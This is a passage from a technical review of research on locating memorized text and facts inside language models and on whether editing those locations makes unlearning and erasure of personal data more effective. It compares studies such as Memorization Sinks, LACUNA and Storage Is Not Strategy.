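Another way to compare the explanations is to apply the same methods to different kinds of text. If imprecision were the only problem, the methods should do about equally badly on every kind. *Memorization Sinks* reports such an experiment, applying Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients to models trained in the ordinary way.

The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They repeated 100 randomly chosen stories 128 times each and included another 20,000 stories once, about 16 million tokens in total. For comparison, they also attached strings of random tokens, called canaries, to 100 stories and repeated these 128 times. They then located neurons with Chang and colleagues' code, ablated varying shares of them, and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text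 and on stories held out of training.

Both methods raised the loss on the repeated text, but neither removed the natural stories cleanly. Integrated Gradients was highly effective on the canaries and less effective on the natural stories. Hard Concrete worked poorly on both and generally did more damage to the model. With both methods, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions of new stories more than removing canaries did. The difference was particularly large for Integrated Gradients.

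*Memorization Sinks* attributes the difference to "mechanistic entanglement", meaning that the same components support both recitation and general language ability. During training, the losses on repeated and new stories fell together, so the model never went through a phase of only memorizing.

The researchers also proved that training can be biased toward entangled solutions in a simplified network with two linear layers. For example, suppose a model has to raise its output by 1 for one memorized sequence and can use two weights. One weight acts on a feature that other texts share, and the other acts on a feature unique to this sequence. Both features have a value of 1. The model could raise the unique feature's weight by 1, but raising each weight by 0.5 produces the same output with a smaller sum of squared changes (0.5 instead of 1). Gradient descent reaches this second solution if both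 weights start at zero. Erasing the sequence completely would then require changing the shared feature's weight as well.

In this example, no other text constrains the shared weight. In real training, other texts would counteract the change. The proof also relies on several assumptions about the features and the size of the weights. It shows that entanglement can arise even when the localization method has no flaw, but not how much entanglement a real language model contains.

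The comparison between stories and canaries is better evidence that the type of text matters. One of several complications is that forgetting a random string can raise the loss much more than forgetting a story. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 per token, whereas a model can predict much of a simple story it has never seen. The methods may therefore seem to erase canaries better partly because the loss on canaries has more room to rise. This doesn't explain why removing the natural stories did more damage to new stories.

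The repetition was also extreme. Copies of 100 stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 stories in the training data, or 39%. The model must have learned much of its general storytelling ability from them, and it predicted new stories better when trained with the repetitions than without them. Entanglement could be weaker in a large model for which any one passage is a tiny fraction of the training data.

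The settings may also have limited the erasure. The researchers chose the Hard Concrete settings that gave the lowest loss on held-out stories after ablation, which favors ablations that change the model less. They also measured damage on new stories rather than on other memorized ones, so the experiment shows how hard it is to separate the recitation of a memorized story from general ability, but not from the recitation of other stories.

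*Memorization Sinks* proposes to avoid the problem during training by reserving some neurons for memorization and activating a different subset of them for each text.

### Ranking weights by what they learned

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues reported what looks like a much more precise localization. They scored individual weights, including those in attention layers, by how much each had helped a Pythia model learn memorized text. They used 64 memorized sequences, half of which occur more than five times in the training data, and 64 control sequences that the model can't recite exactly.

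They used the same simulated training steps as in their layer-by-layer analysis, but gave each weight its own score

I = −g · u

where *u* is the amount that training on the sequence subtracts from the weight, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on that sequence, averaged over the step. If *g* is 2 and *u* is 0.001, the score is −0.002, which means that the update lowered the loss by 0.002. The researchers added up each weight's scores over all 64 sequences and all the saved copies up to a chosen point in training. They then set the weights with the most negative totals to zero in the finished model.

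In Pythia-1B, using scores from the first 2,000 steps, zeroing 0.02% of the weights brought the number of exactly recited sequences close to zero. Using scores from later in training, 0.002% was enough. These are percentages of the roughly 800 million non-embedding weights, or about 160,000 and 16,000 weights. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. In every model they tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers could zero enough weights to stop recitation while leaving the control loss largely unchanged. Replacing the weights with the average of their group worked about as well as setting them to zero.

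The researchers left out the embedding weights, which represent individual tokens at the model's input and output, because ablating them damaged the control text at the same rate as it stopped recitation. These weights had dominated the ranking when they were eligible. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the high scores are an artifact of training and don't reflect a causal role in memorization.

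The failure also shows that the score measures something different from what the ablation removes. Suppose a weight is 0.5, and training on the memorized sequences contributed 0.001 of that. The score concerns the 0.001, but zeroing the weight also removes the other 0.499, which the model learned from other text. The same is true of weights outside the embeddings, although zeroing those did little damage to the controls.

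### Particular memories or shared machinery?

Eichin and colleagues say that their ablations identify "the locations of the memories". The small number of weights and the modest damage to the controls support this, but the experiment didn't test whether the weights are specific to particular sequences. The researchers ranked the weights for all 64 sequences together, then tested the ablation on the same 64. A weight that helps with every recitation would get a high total score. The controls can't show whether the ablated weights are of this kind, because the model doesn't recite the control texts.

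The timing of the scores also suggests a shared mechanism. Step 2,000 is less than 2% of the way through Pythia's training, so the model had not yet seen most of its training text. The weights the researchers could already identify by then are more likely to belong to a general mechanism for reciting text than to a finished store of 64 passages. The later scores, which needed only a tenth as many weights, could include more that is specific to the sequences.

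Eichin and colleagues found more direct evidence of sharing by comparing the sequences with one another. Training on one frequently repeated sequence tended to change the weights in a direction that also helped with others. Until about step 20,000, this agreement came largely from attention heads in the lower layers. The researchers therefore zeroed heads one at a time in the three attention layers where the agreement was strongest.

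This search found the bottom-layer head whose removal stops nearly all recitation in the smaller models. Removing it left the recitation of only 5 of the 32 frequent sequences and 1 of the 32 rare ones intact. The researchers call this a shared mechanism for memorization. In the larger models, no single head had this effect, and the agreement was strongest in higher layers. The researchers suggest that these models have a more refined mechanism with several copies.

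Many of the individually ranked weights may belong to the same shared mechanism, since most of them are also in attention layers. If many of the 16,000 weights are in that one head, the two ablations are largely the same intervention. To check whether the weights hold specific memories, the researchers could rank them using 32 of the sequences and test the ablation on the other 32. When Merullo and colleagues tested BalancedSubnet on held-out passages this way, the model stopped reciting nearly all of them.

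The model could also retain most of the memorized text even if it recites almost no sequences exactly, because one wrong token is enough to fail the test.

### An attention head that looks for rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) connected recitation with a single attention head before Eichin and colleagues did. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, they studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the same text collection as Pythia. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 paragraphs where it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

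Stoehr and colleagues looked for weights whose gradients were large under an objective that makes memorized paragraphs less likely while keeping the model's behavior on the other paragraphs unchanged. One attention head in a low layer stood out. It attended mainly to the rarest words in the prompt, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the words were. The researchers speculate that the model uses a paragraph's rare words to identify it and look up the rest.

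If this is right, ablating the head would make every memorized sequence hard to retrieve but leave the sequences stored in the model.

The researchers then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps. This made the model forget more of the memorized paragraphs, and changed its other continuations less, than training all the weights did. Training a random 0.1% didn't work, so the choice of weights mattered. But the researchers combined the gradients from 50 memorized paragraphs, and tried to protect only paragraphs that the model hadn't memorized. Like the Pythia experiment, this can't show whether one memorized paragraph could be removed without the rest. Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorization was spread across many layers and components, even though this head was prominent.

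Changing a single word in the prompt also sometimes disrupted a recitation. In one case, replacing "email" with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens by 45, although the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. However, the researchers counted correct tokens only up to the first mistake. In another example, the altered prompt made the model write "03" instead of "three actions" and then continue with the memorized text as before. This continuation scored 0 out of 50.

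Chang and colleagues searched only feed-forward neurons, so none of the methods they compared could have found either of these attention heads. Two addresses that depend on the same head might therefore look separable in their confusion matrix because they have separate feed-forward neurons. Sequences might also look inseparable because they share feed-forward neurons, even if the attention heads retrieve different information for each. A test that searched both attention heads and feed-forward neurons could distinguish these cases.

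### Which sequences should a test include?

Some sequences that a model recites exactly are partly or wholly predictable from the prompt. For example, one prompt in Stoehr and colleagues' collection contains the sentence "get three actions in your inbox every week" and ends partway through a repetition of it. The model can finish the repetition by copying, but it can't copy the next part, which thanks the reader for signing up and advertises a particular magazine.

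Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to separate sequences that a model guesses from those it recalls. They used 64-token passages from the training data of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. A passage counted as recited if a model could produce the last 32 tokens exactly from the first 32. They classified a recited passage as guessed if the first 32 tokens determined about half or more of the continuation, for example through repetition or a numbered pattern, and as recalled otherwise.

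They then trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorized using only the language model's attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The lowest F1 score for any of the three classes was 89.0%. For an older four-class classification, which separated memorized texts partly by how often they occurred in the training data, the lowest was 64.7%. Four classes are harder to sort than three, but a gap remains after adjusting for chance (about 84% against 53%).

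Guessed passages had distinctive attention patterns in the lower layers, often linking a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence, while recalled passages had them in the highest layers, mainly between neighboring tokens. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo study were computer code, whose strict syntax makes many continuations predictable. They suggest that the low-layer head reported in that study may mostly help with guessing and may matter less for other kinds of memorized text.

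This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Dentan and colleagues defined guessed passages partly by textual overlap, and repeated text produces diagonal lines in the attention weights. The networks could therefore recognize guessed passages by detecting repetition, which would reveal little about how the language model stores text. They also left out the feed-forward layers and didn't ablate anything, so they haven't shown that the layers with distinctive patterns cause the recitations.

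The distinction still matters for deletion tests. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of exactly recited passages are guessed. To stop a model from finishing a repeated sentence, an ablation has to weaken the model's ability to copy, which it needs for much other text. A successful erasure is therefore expected to damage other sequences, so such damage is little evidence of how good the localization method is.

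Huang and colleagues found similar cases among sequences that Pythia-6.9B could recite although they seemed to be very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed templates, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases. The model could already produce some of them before they appeared in its training. Where versions from earlier in training are available, researchers can use them to filter out such sequences, since a model can't have memorized a text it had not yet seen.

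Chang and colleagues' collections probably contain many predictable passages. They required at least 16 different tokens per suffix, which excludes the most repetitive text but not templates or familiar patterns. GPT2-XL's set has 11 ordered lists, including the alphabet and the US presidents, and it's hard to say how much information about the alphabet a model should retain after a perfect deletion. The boilerplate in the Pythia collections poses a similar problem.

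Recalled sequences also contain predictable tokens, so removing every guessed sequence wouldn't be enough. Huang and colleagues tested which memorized tokens depend on the prompt by replacing the model's internal state at one prompt token with the state from a random text. If the model still predicted the next memorized token, that prediction didn't depend on the replaced state. Only some of the memorized tokens depended on the part of the prompt that triggers the recitation, and the model produced the others through ordinary language modeling. A fairer deletion score would count only the tokens that a similar model gets wrong without having seen the text.

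Random strings avoid the problem of predictability, but they are generally harder for models to memorize. After a single exposure, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce roughly 12 tokens of a sequence, but only about 5 when Huang and colleagues shuffled it. *Memorization Sinks* suggests that random strings are also easier to remove afterwards. A benchmark made only of random strings would therefore exaggerate how well a method works on poems or news articles. It might be more realistic for phone numbers or passwords, which are close to random even when the text around them is not.

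The choice of negatives depends on what the deletion is for. Chang and colleagues removed only near-duplicates from the negatives, so two quotations from the same web page could be negatives for each other. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether related sequences should be negatives. If someone wants their own address removed, other people's addresses are the most important negatives, because the model should keep them. But when a publisher wants a whole book removed, the other passages from that book are additional targets, and erasing them along with the first is the desired result.

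## Does knowing the right location make removal work better?

Locating information helps unlearning only if changing the weights that store it removes it better than changing other weights. Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between where a fact seemed to be stored and where editing it worked (see the first section).

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing disrupts a prompt, then measures how much restoring part of the model's computation raises the probability of the original answer. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words that name the subject lowers the probability to 0.001. Causal tracing then reruns the noisy prompt with the feed-forward results of a few neighboring layers copied from the undisturbed run. If this raised the probability to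 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54% of the full recovery.

ROME, the method used to edit the facts, changes the output vectors of one feed-forward layer. If editing a fact where it is stored helped, edits should succeed most at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

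ROME succeeded almost completely at nearly every layer, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%, so knowing where tracing placed a fact was almost no help in erasing it.

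Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at another layer can override what the storing layers contribute. They still think causal tracing reveals which parts of the network carry the information while the model answers, but that is a separate question from where to intervene.

### Successful edits in the wrong place

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where a successful edit is no evidence of location, although it first looks like strong evidence.

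In one experiment, researchers edited 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to make its answers more truthful. An existing method had picked the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads improved the answers far more than doing the same with random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

The fixed vectors came from the same activations that the method had used to choose the heads, which could have favored the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective, and the original method would not have chosen any of them.

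Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and edits at many points in a model may make it more or less truthful. A phone number is more specific, so these results don't show that editing any attention head could remove one. But the results show that a comparison with random locations can mislead unless the experimenter also chooses the edits at those locations well.

### Unlearning in a known location

The failures so far could mean that location doesn't matter, or that the methods found the wrong location. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these explanations by storing the information in a location chosen in advance.

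Lee and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters forget 10% of it and keep the rest. A model that forgets more of the target usually also loses more of everything else, so comparing two methods at a single point can favor one just because of when its unlearning stopped. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, which gave a curve of forgetting against retention, and used the area under the curve as the score.

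Both sides of the curve show extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete after seeing the beginning. If a model needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right, the extraction strength is 0.6.

Before the controlled experiment, they compared three existing ways of choosing output vectors, including the Activations method, with a random choice of the same size. The random 10% scored highest in both models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.529, compared with 0.522 for Activations. The random vectors needed a learning rate six times as high as the Activations vectors did, so the Activations vectors may well have had more influence per step, but they didn't produce a better trade-off.

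The controlled experiment has three steps:

1. Train the whole model on the answers it should keep. This model has never seen the other answers, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Choose 10% of the output vectors at random and train only those on the answers it should later forget.
3. Unlearn these answers by changing either the same vectors (the oracle) or an equal number of random vectors from the rest of the model.

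The table shows the average area over five random choices of vectors, for four unlearning objectives.

| Objective | What it trains the model to do | Llama 3.1 8B: random | Oracle | OLMo 2 7B: random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Make the answer less probable | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | Make it less probable than in the original model | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
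| DPO | Prefer a reply such as "I don't know" | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | Scramble the internal signals for the question | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Lee and colleagues also compared forgetting when the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness, and the oracle did better in five of those eight comparisons. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Scores varied by roughly 0.01 to 0.03 between random choices, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage but not a large one.

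The result was similar for 2,025 invented personal records containing details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The oracle scored 0.482 and the random vectors 0.473 (p = 0.44).

### Canceling instead of restoring

The objectives may have been the problem, since they depend only on the model's final output and don't directly constrain individual layers. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match the ideal model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the vectors that held the information.

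The sum o = Σ hᵢvᵢ shows how this is possible. Suppose storing an answer added (2, 0) to the output vector of neuron 1, whose activation on the question is 1. This moved the layer's output by (2, 0). Subtracting (2, 0) from the same vector restores the old output, but so does subtracting (4, 0) from neuron 2's output vector if that neuron's activation on the question is 0.5.

The two edits differ on other inputs. If someone rewords the question so that neuron 1 is still active but neuron 2 is not, the first edit still works, but the second leaves the full (2, 0) in place. If neuron 2 is also active on unrelated text, the second edit changes the output there too. With thousands of vectors to adjust, training can probably spread the correction so that it does little damage to the model's output on the text being measured.

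Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters, and their evidence supports this for the outputs they measured. But they didn't train the unlearned models further to see whether the answers would return. Further training could bring the answers back more easily if unlearning only cancelled the stored information instead of removing it.

### Personal data in chosen weights

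LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, includes such a test. It also refines the injection benchmark by storing information in individual weights instead of whole output vectors.

The information consists of 1,200 profiles of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group has its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and no two groups share a weight. The eligible weights include attention and feed-forward weights but exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks of the network. When a training example comes from a profile, the program zeroes the gradient for every weight outside the 5% that belongs to that profile's group. Ordinary text updates all the weights.

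The researchers trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in this way. Profile text and questions about the profiles made up 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens (44%), far more than any person's details would in normal training. Even so, the models didn't memorize the details well enough to be useful when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Scores on general tests stayed close to those of the original models.

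The models then have to forget details from three groups and retain details from the other three. The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers, each with 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain.

LACUNA measures localization by whether a method changes the forget groups' weights more than the others. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere, with ties counted as half. Suppose two forget weights change by 0.3 and 0.1, and three other weights change by 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The forget weight has the larger change in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A method that edits indiscriminately gets about 0.5, and one that gives every forget weight a higher score than every other weight gets 1.

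Some scores measure the size of a change, while others measure whether it reverses what training did to store the profiles, or how it compares with the change the same method makes in a control model. Boglioni and colleagues report the highest AUC that any applicable score gives, so a low result isn't due to an unlucky choice of score.

Three of the four methods tested already existed. SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but less strongly once they are improbable. AlphaEdit overwrites facts in a few early and middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. The fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the list of weights that hold the profiles to be forgotten and can change only those weights. It raises the loss on the answers to forget and lowers the loss on the answers to retain.

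The table gives results for email addresses. The second and third columns show the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1B model* | | | | |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
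| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| *7B model* | | | | |
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO makes the 1B model forget most of the email addresses, although its edits hardly distinguish the weights that hold them from the rest. The oracle forgets more and keeps everything it should. In the 7B model, MemFlex, with an AUC of 0.500, matches the oracle in the first three columns. But the average probability the model gives to a full answer in the retain set falls to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

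The researchers then tested whether the forgotten details would come back. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized, and prompted it up to 200 times for each profile in the forget set. A profile counted as leaked if the model revealed the detail even once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the fewest profiles and SimNPO leaked somewhat more, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set.

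The pattern is weaker for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an unexplained exception. The oracle also wasn't always the best at forgetting. After oracle removal, the 7B model still predicted 11.0% of the tokens in the phone numbers it was meant to forget, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO.

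### How much does the oracle prove?

The oracle could change only weights in the forget groups, so its high AUC is not evidence that its edits were well chosen. If it changed 83% of those weights and left the other 17% unchanged, the AUC for size of change would be 0.915. The informative results are how well the oracle forgets and how little it leaks.

Boglioni and colleagues take these results as evidence that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But the oracle differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in the number and location of the weights it can change. Changing only 15% of the eligible weights might limit the damage wherever those weights are. The researchers don't report running the same objective on an equal number of random weights, the comparison Lee and colleagues made, or on the whole model.

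The design also makes a precise edit unusually safe. Forget and retain profiles have separate weights, so the oracle can ruin the weights for the forget profiles without touching any that training on the retain profiles changed. It mainly risks damaging general abilities, because ordinary text trained all the weights. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, training on the answers to keep had changed every vector, including the oracle's. Ordinary training doesn't separate people's details either, so a real developer who knew exactly where the details to remove were stored might find that the same weights hold details the model should keep.

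The forget and retain sets in each test also cover different kinds of detail, so a model that has to forget email addresses, for instance, has to retain some other field. The researchers chose this because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets had the same kind. As a result, a method could do well by making the model worse at giving anyone's email address. The attack is a partial check on this, since it retrains the model to answer personal questions, but requiring the model to retain other people's email addresses would be a more direct check.

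LACUNA scores the weights that an unlearning method changed, so a low AUC doesn't show that a localization method pointed to the wrong place. SimNPO doesn't try to locate anything. For AlphaEdit, Boglioni and colleagues relied on earlier advice about which layers to edit and didn't run causal tracing. AlphaEdit and MemFlex also work with whole matrices or modules, whereas LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random. Even a method that chose single neurons would score about 0.5 for its choice, since roughly 15% of the eligible weights in any neuron's output vector belong to the forget groups. To test attribution on these models, researchers would have to score individual weights and compare the ranking with the true list, without unlearning anything.

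### When the storage site is not the best place to edit

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, measured a locator's accuracy separately from the success of the edits. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added to a larger one. Without using any unlearning results, their locator identified where the facts were with an AUROC (the same measure as LACUNA's AUC) of 0.981. When it compared facts in pairs, it got 17 of 18 pairs right.

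They then unlearned each of 36 facts twice, once by adjusting the parameters that held the fact and once by adjusting the other set. Both runs used the same objective, the same number of steps and about 6 million adjustable parameters. Unlearning worked better on the set that held the fact in only 17 of the 36 cases.

The adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts because it was much easier to use for unlearning. If half of the facts were in each set, as the 18 pairs suggest, always choosing the adapter would match the storage site about half the time. The experiment shows that an accurate locator can identify a poor place for unlearning when the candidate places differ in other ways. It is weaker evidence that storage makes no difference between places of the same kind, which Lee and colleagues tested more directly.

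Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the predicted effect of the update instead. For each neuron's output vector, they use gradients to estimate four effects of a small unlearning step and combine them into

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R the damage to the data to retain, P the damage to other protected behavior and N the change on neutral text. The constant ε prevents division by zero. When N is 1, P is no larger than R and ε is negligible, a vector with F = 5 and R = 1 scores 4, while one with F = 8 and R = 6 scores 2. The second vector is predicted to cause more forgetting, but it scores lower because it would do more damage to the data to retain.

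In a comparison based on TOFU, their full method, which can also revise the selection during training, did better than ten alternatives in 19 of 20 cases. But it beat a random selection by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. It beat WAGLE, one of the attribution methods that Lee and colleagues had tested, by 0.136 and 0.298. With both objectives, the random selection did better than seven of the other nine alternatives.

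On the 7B LACUNA model, a random selection of output vectors did much worse, ranking last among the same ten alternatives with SimNPO and ninth with NPO. The weights assigned to the forget groups are spread almost evenly over the vectors, so the other methods can't have done better by selecting more of those weights. The forget-group weights in some vectors may hold more of the information, or those vectors may just be easier to adjust without side effects.

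The ranking of methods also depended heavily on the unlearning objective. Projected Causal ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. The facts were stored in the same place in both tests, so their location alone can't explain the change in ranking.

A correct location can also become wrong during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked which components mattered for various tasks and found that they shifted during fine-tuning, more in attention than in feed-forward layers.

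### How the results fit together

Hase and colleagues, Wang and Veitch, and Lee and colleagues measured whether a model's answers changed after an edit, and an optimizer can often change them by editing any of many places. LACUNA also measured whether the information returned after more training, and the location may matter more for that. In the example with two neurons, canceling the stored (2, 0) works only while both activations keep the right proportion. Further training could disturb that proportion and expose the answer again, whereas restoring the original vector would remove the stored answer.

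Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found evidence that knowing the right location makes removal work better in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed which sport the models associated with certain athletes, and compared edits to the layers that seem to look up the fact with edits to components chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the original knowledge returned after edits to the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

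Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to find the parts of a model that turn a fact into an answer, so an edit there can leave the fact itself available to other parts. Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing and a method that zeroes representations, and poor results for those two don't rule out better methods. But Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers by analyzing the model, without a known storage site to check them against. The difference in relearning also appeared in only one of their tasks. In the others, the knowledge returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever components they edited.

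How much a good location helps also depends on how freely the removal method can change the model. Unlearning by further training can compensate for a bad location by adjusting millions of weights, which ablation can't do, so a good location can be essential for ablation and still add little to unlearning by further training.

All these unlearning experiments used facts or personal details, which a model can express in many contexts. A memorized passage has fixed wording and follows a particular prefix, so canceling it could be easier, but a longer suffix gives the model more places to resume the passage. Researchers could test whether location matters for lasting removal by planting such passages as LACUNA plants profiles, unlearning them with the same objective in either the true weights or an equal number of other weights, and then training both models further.
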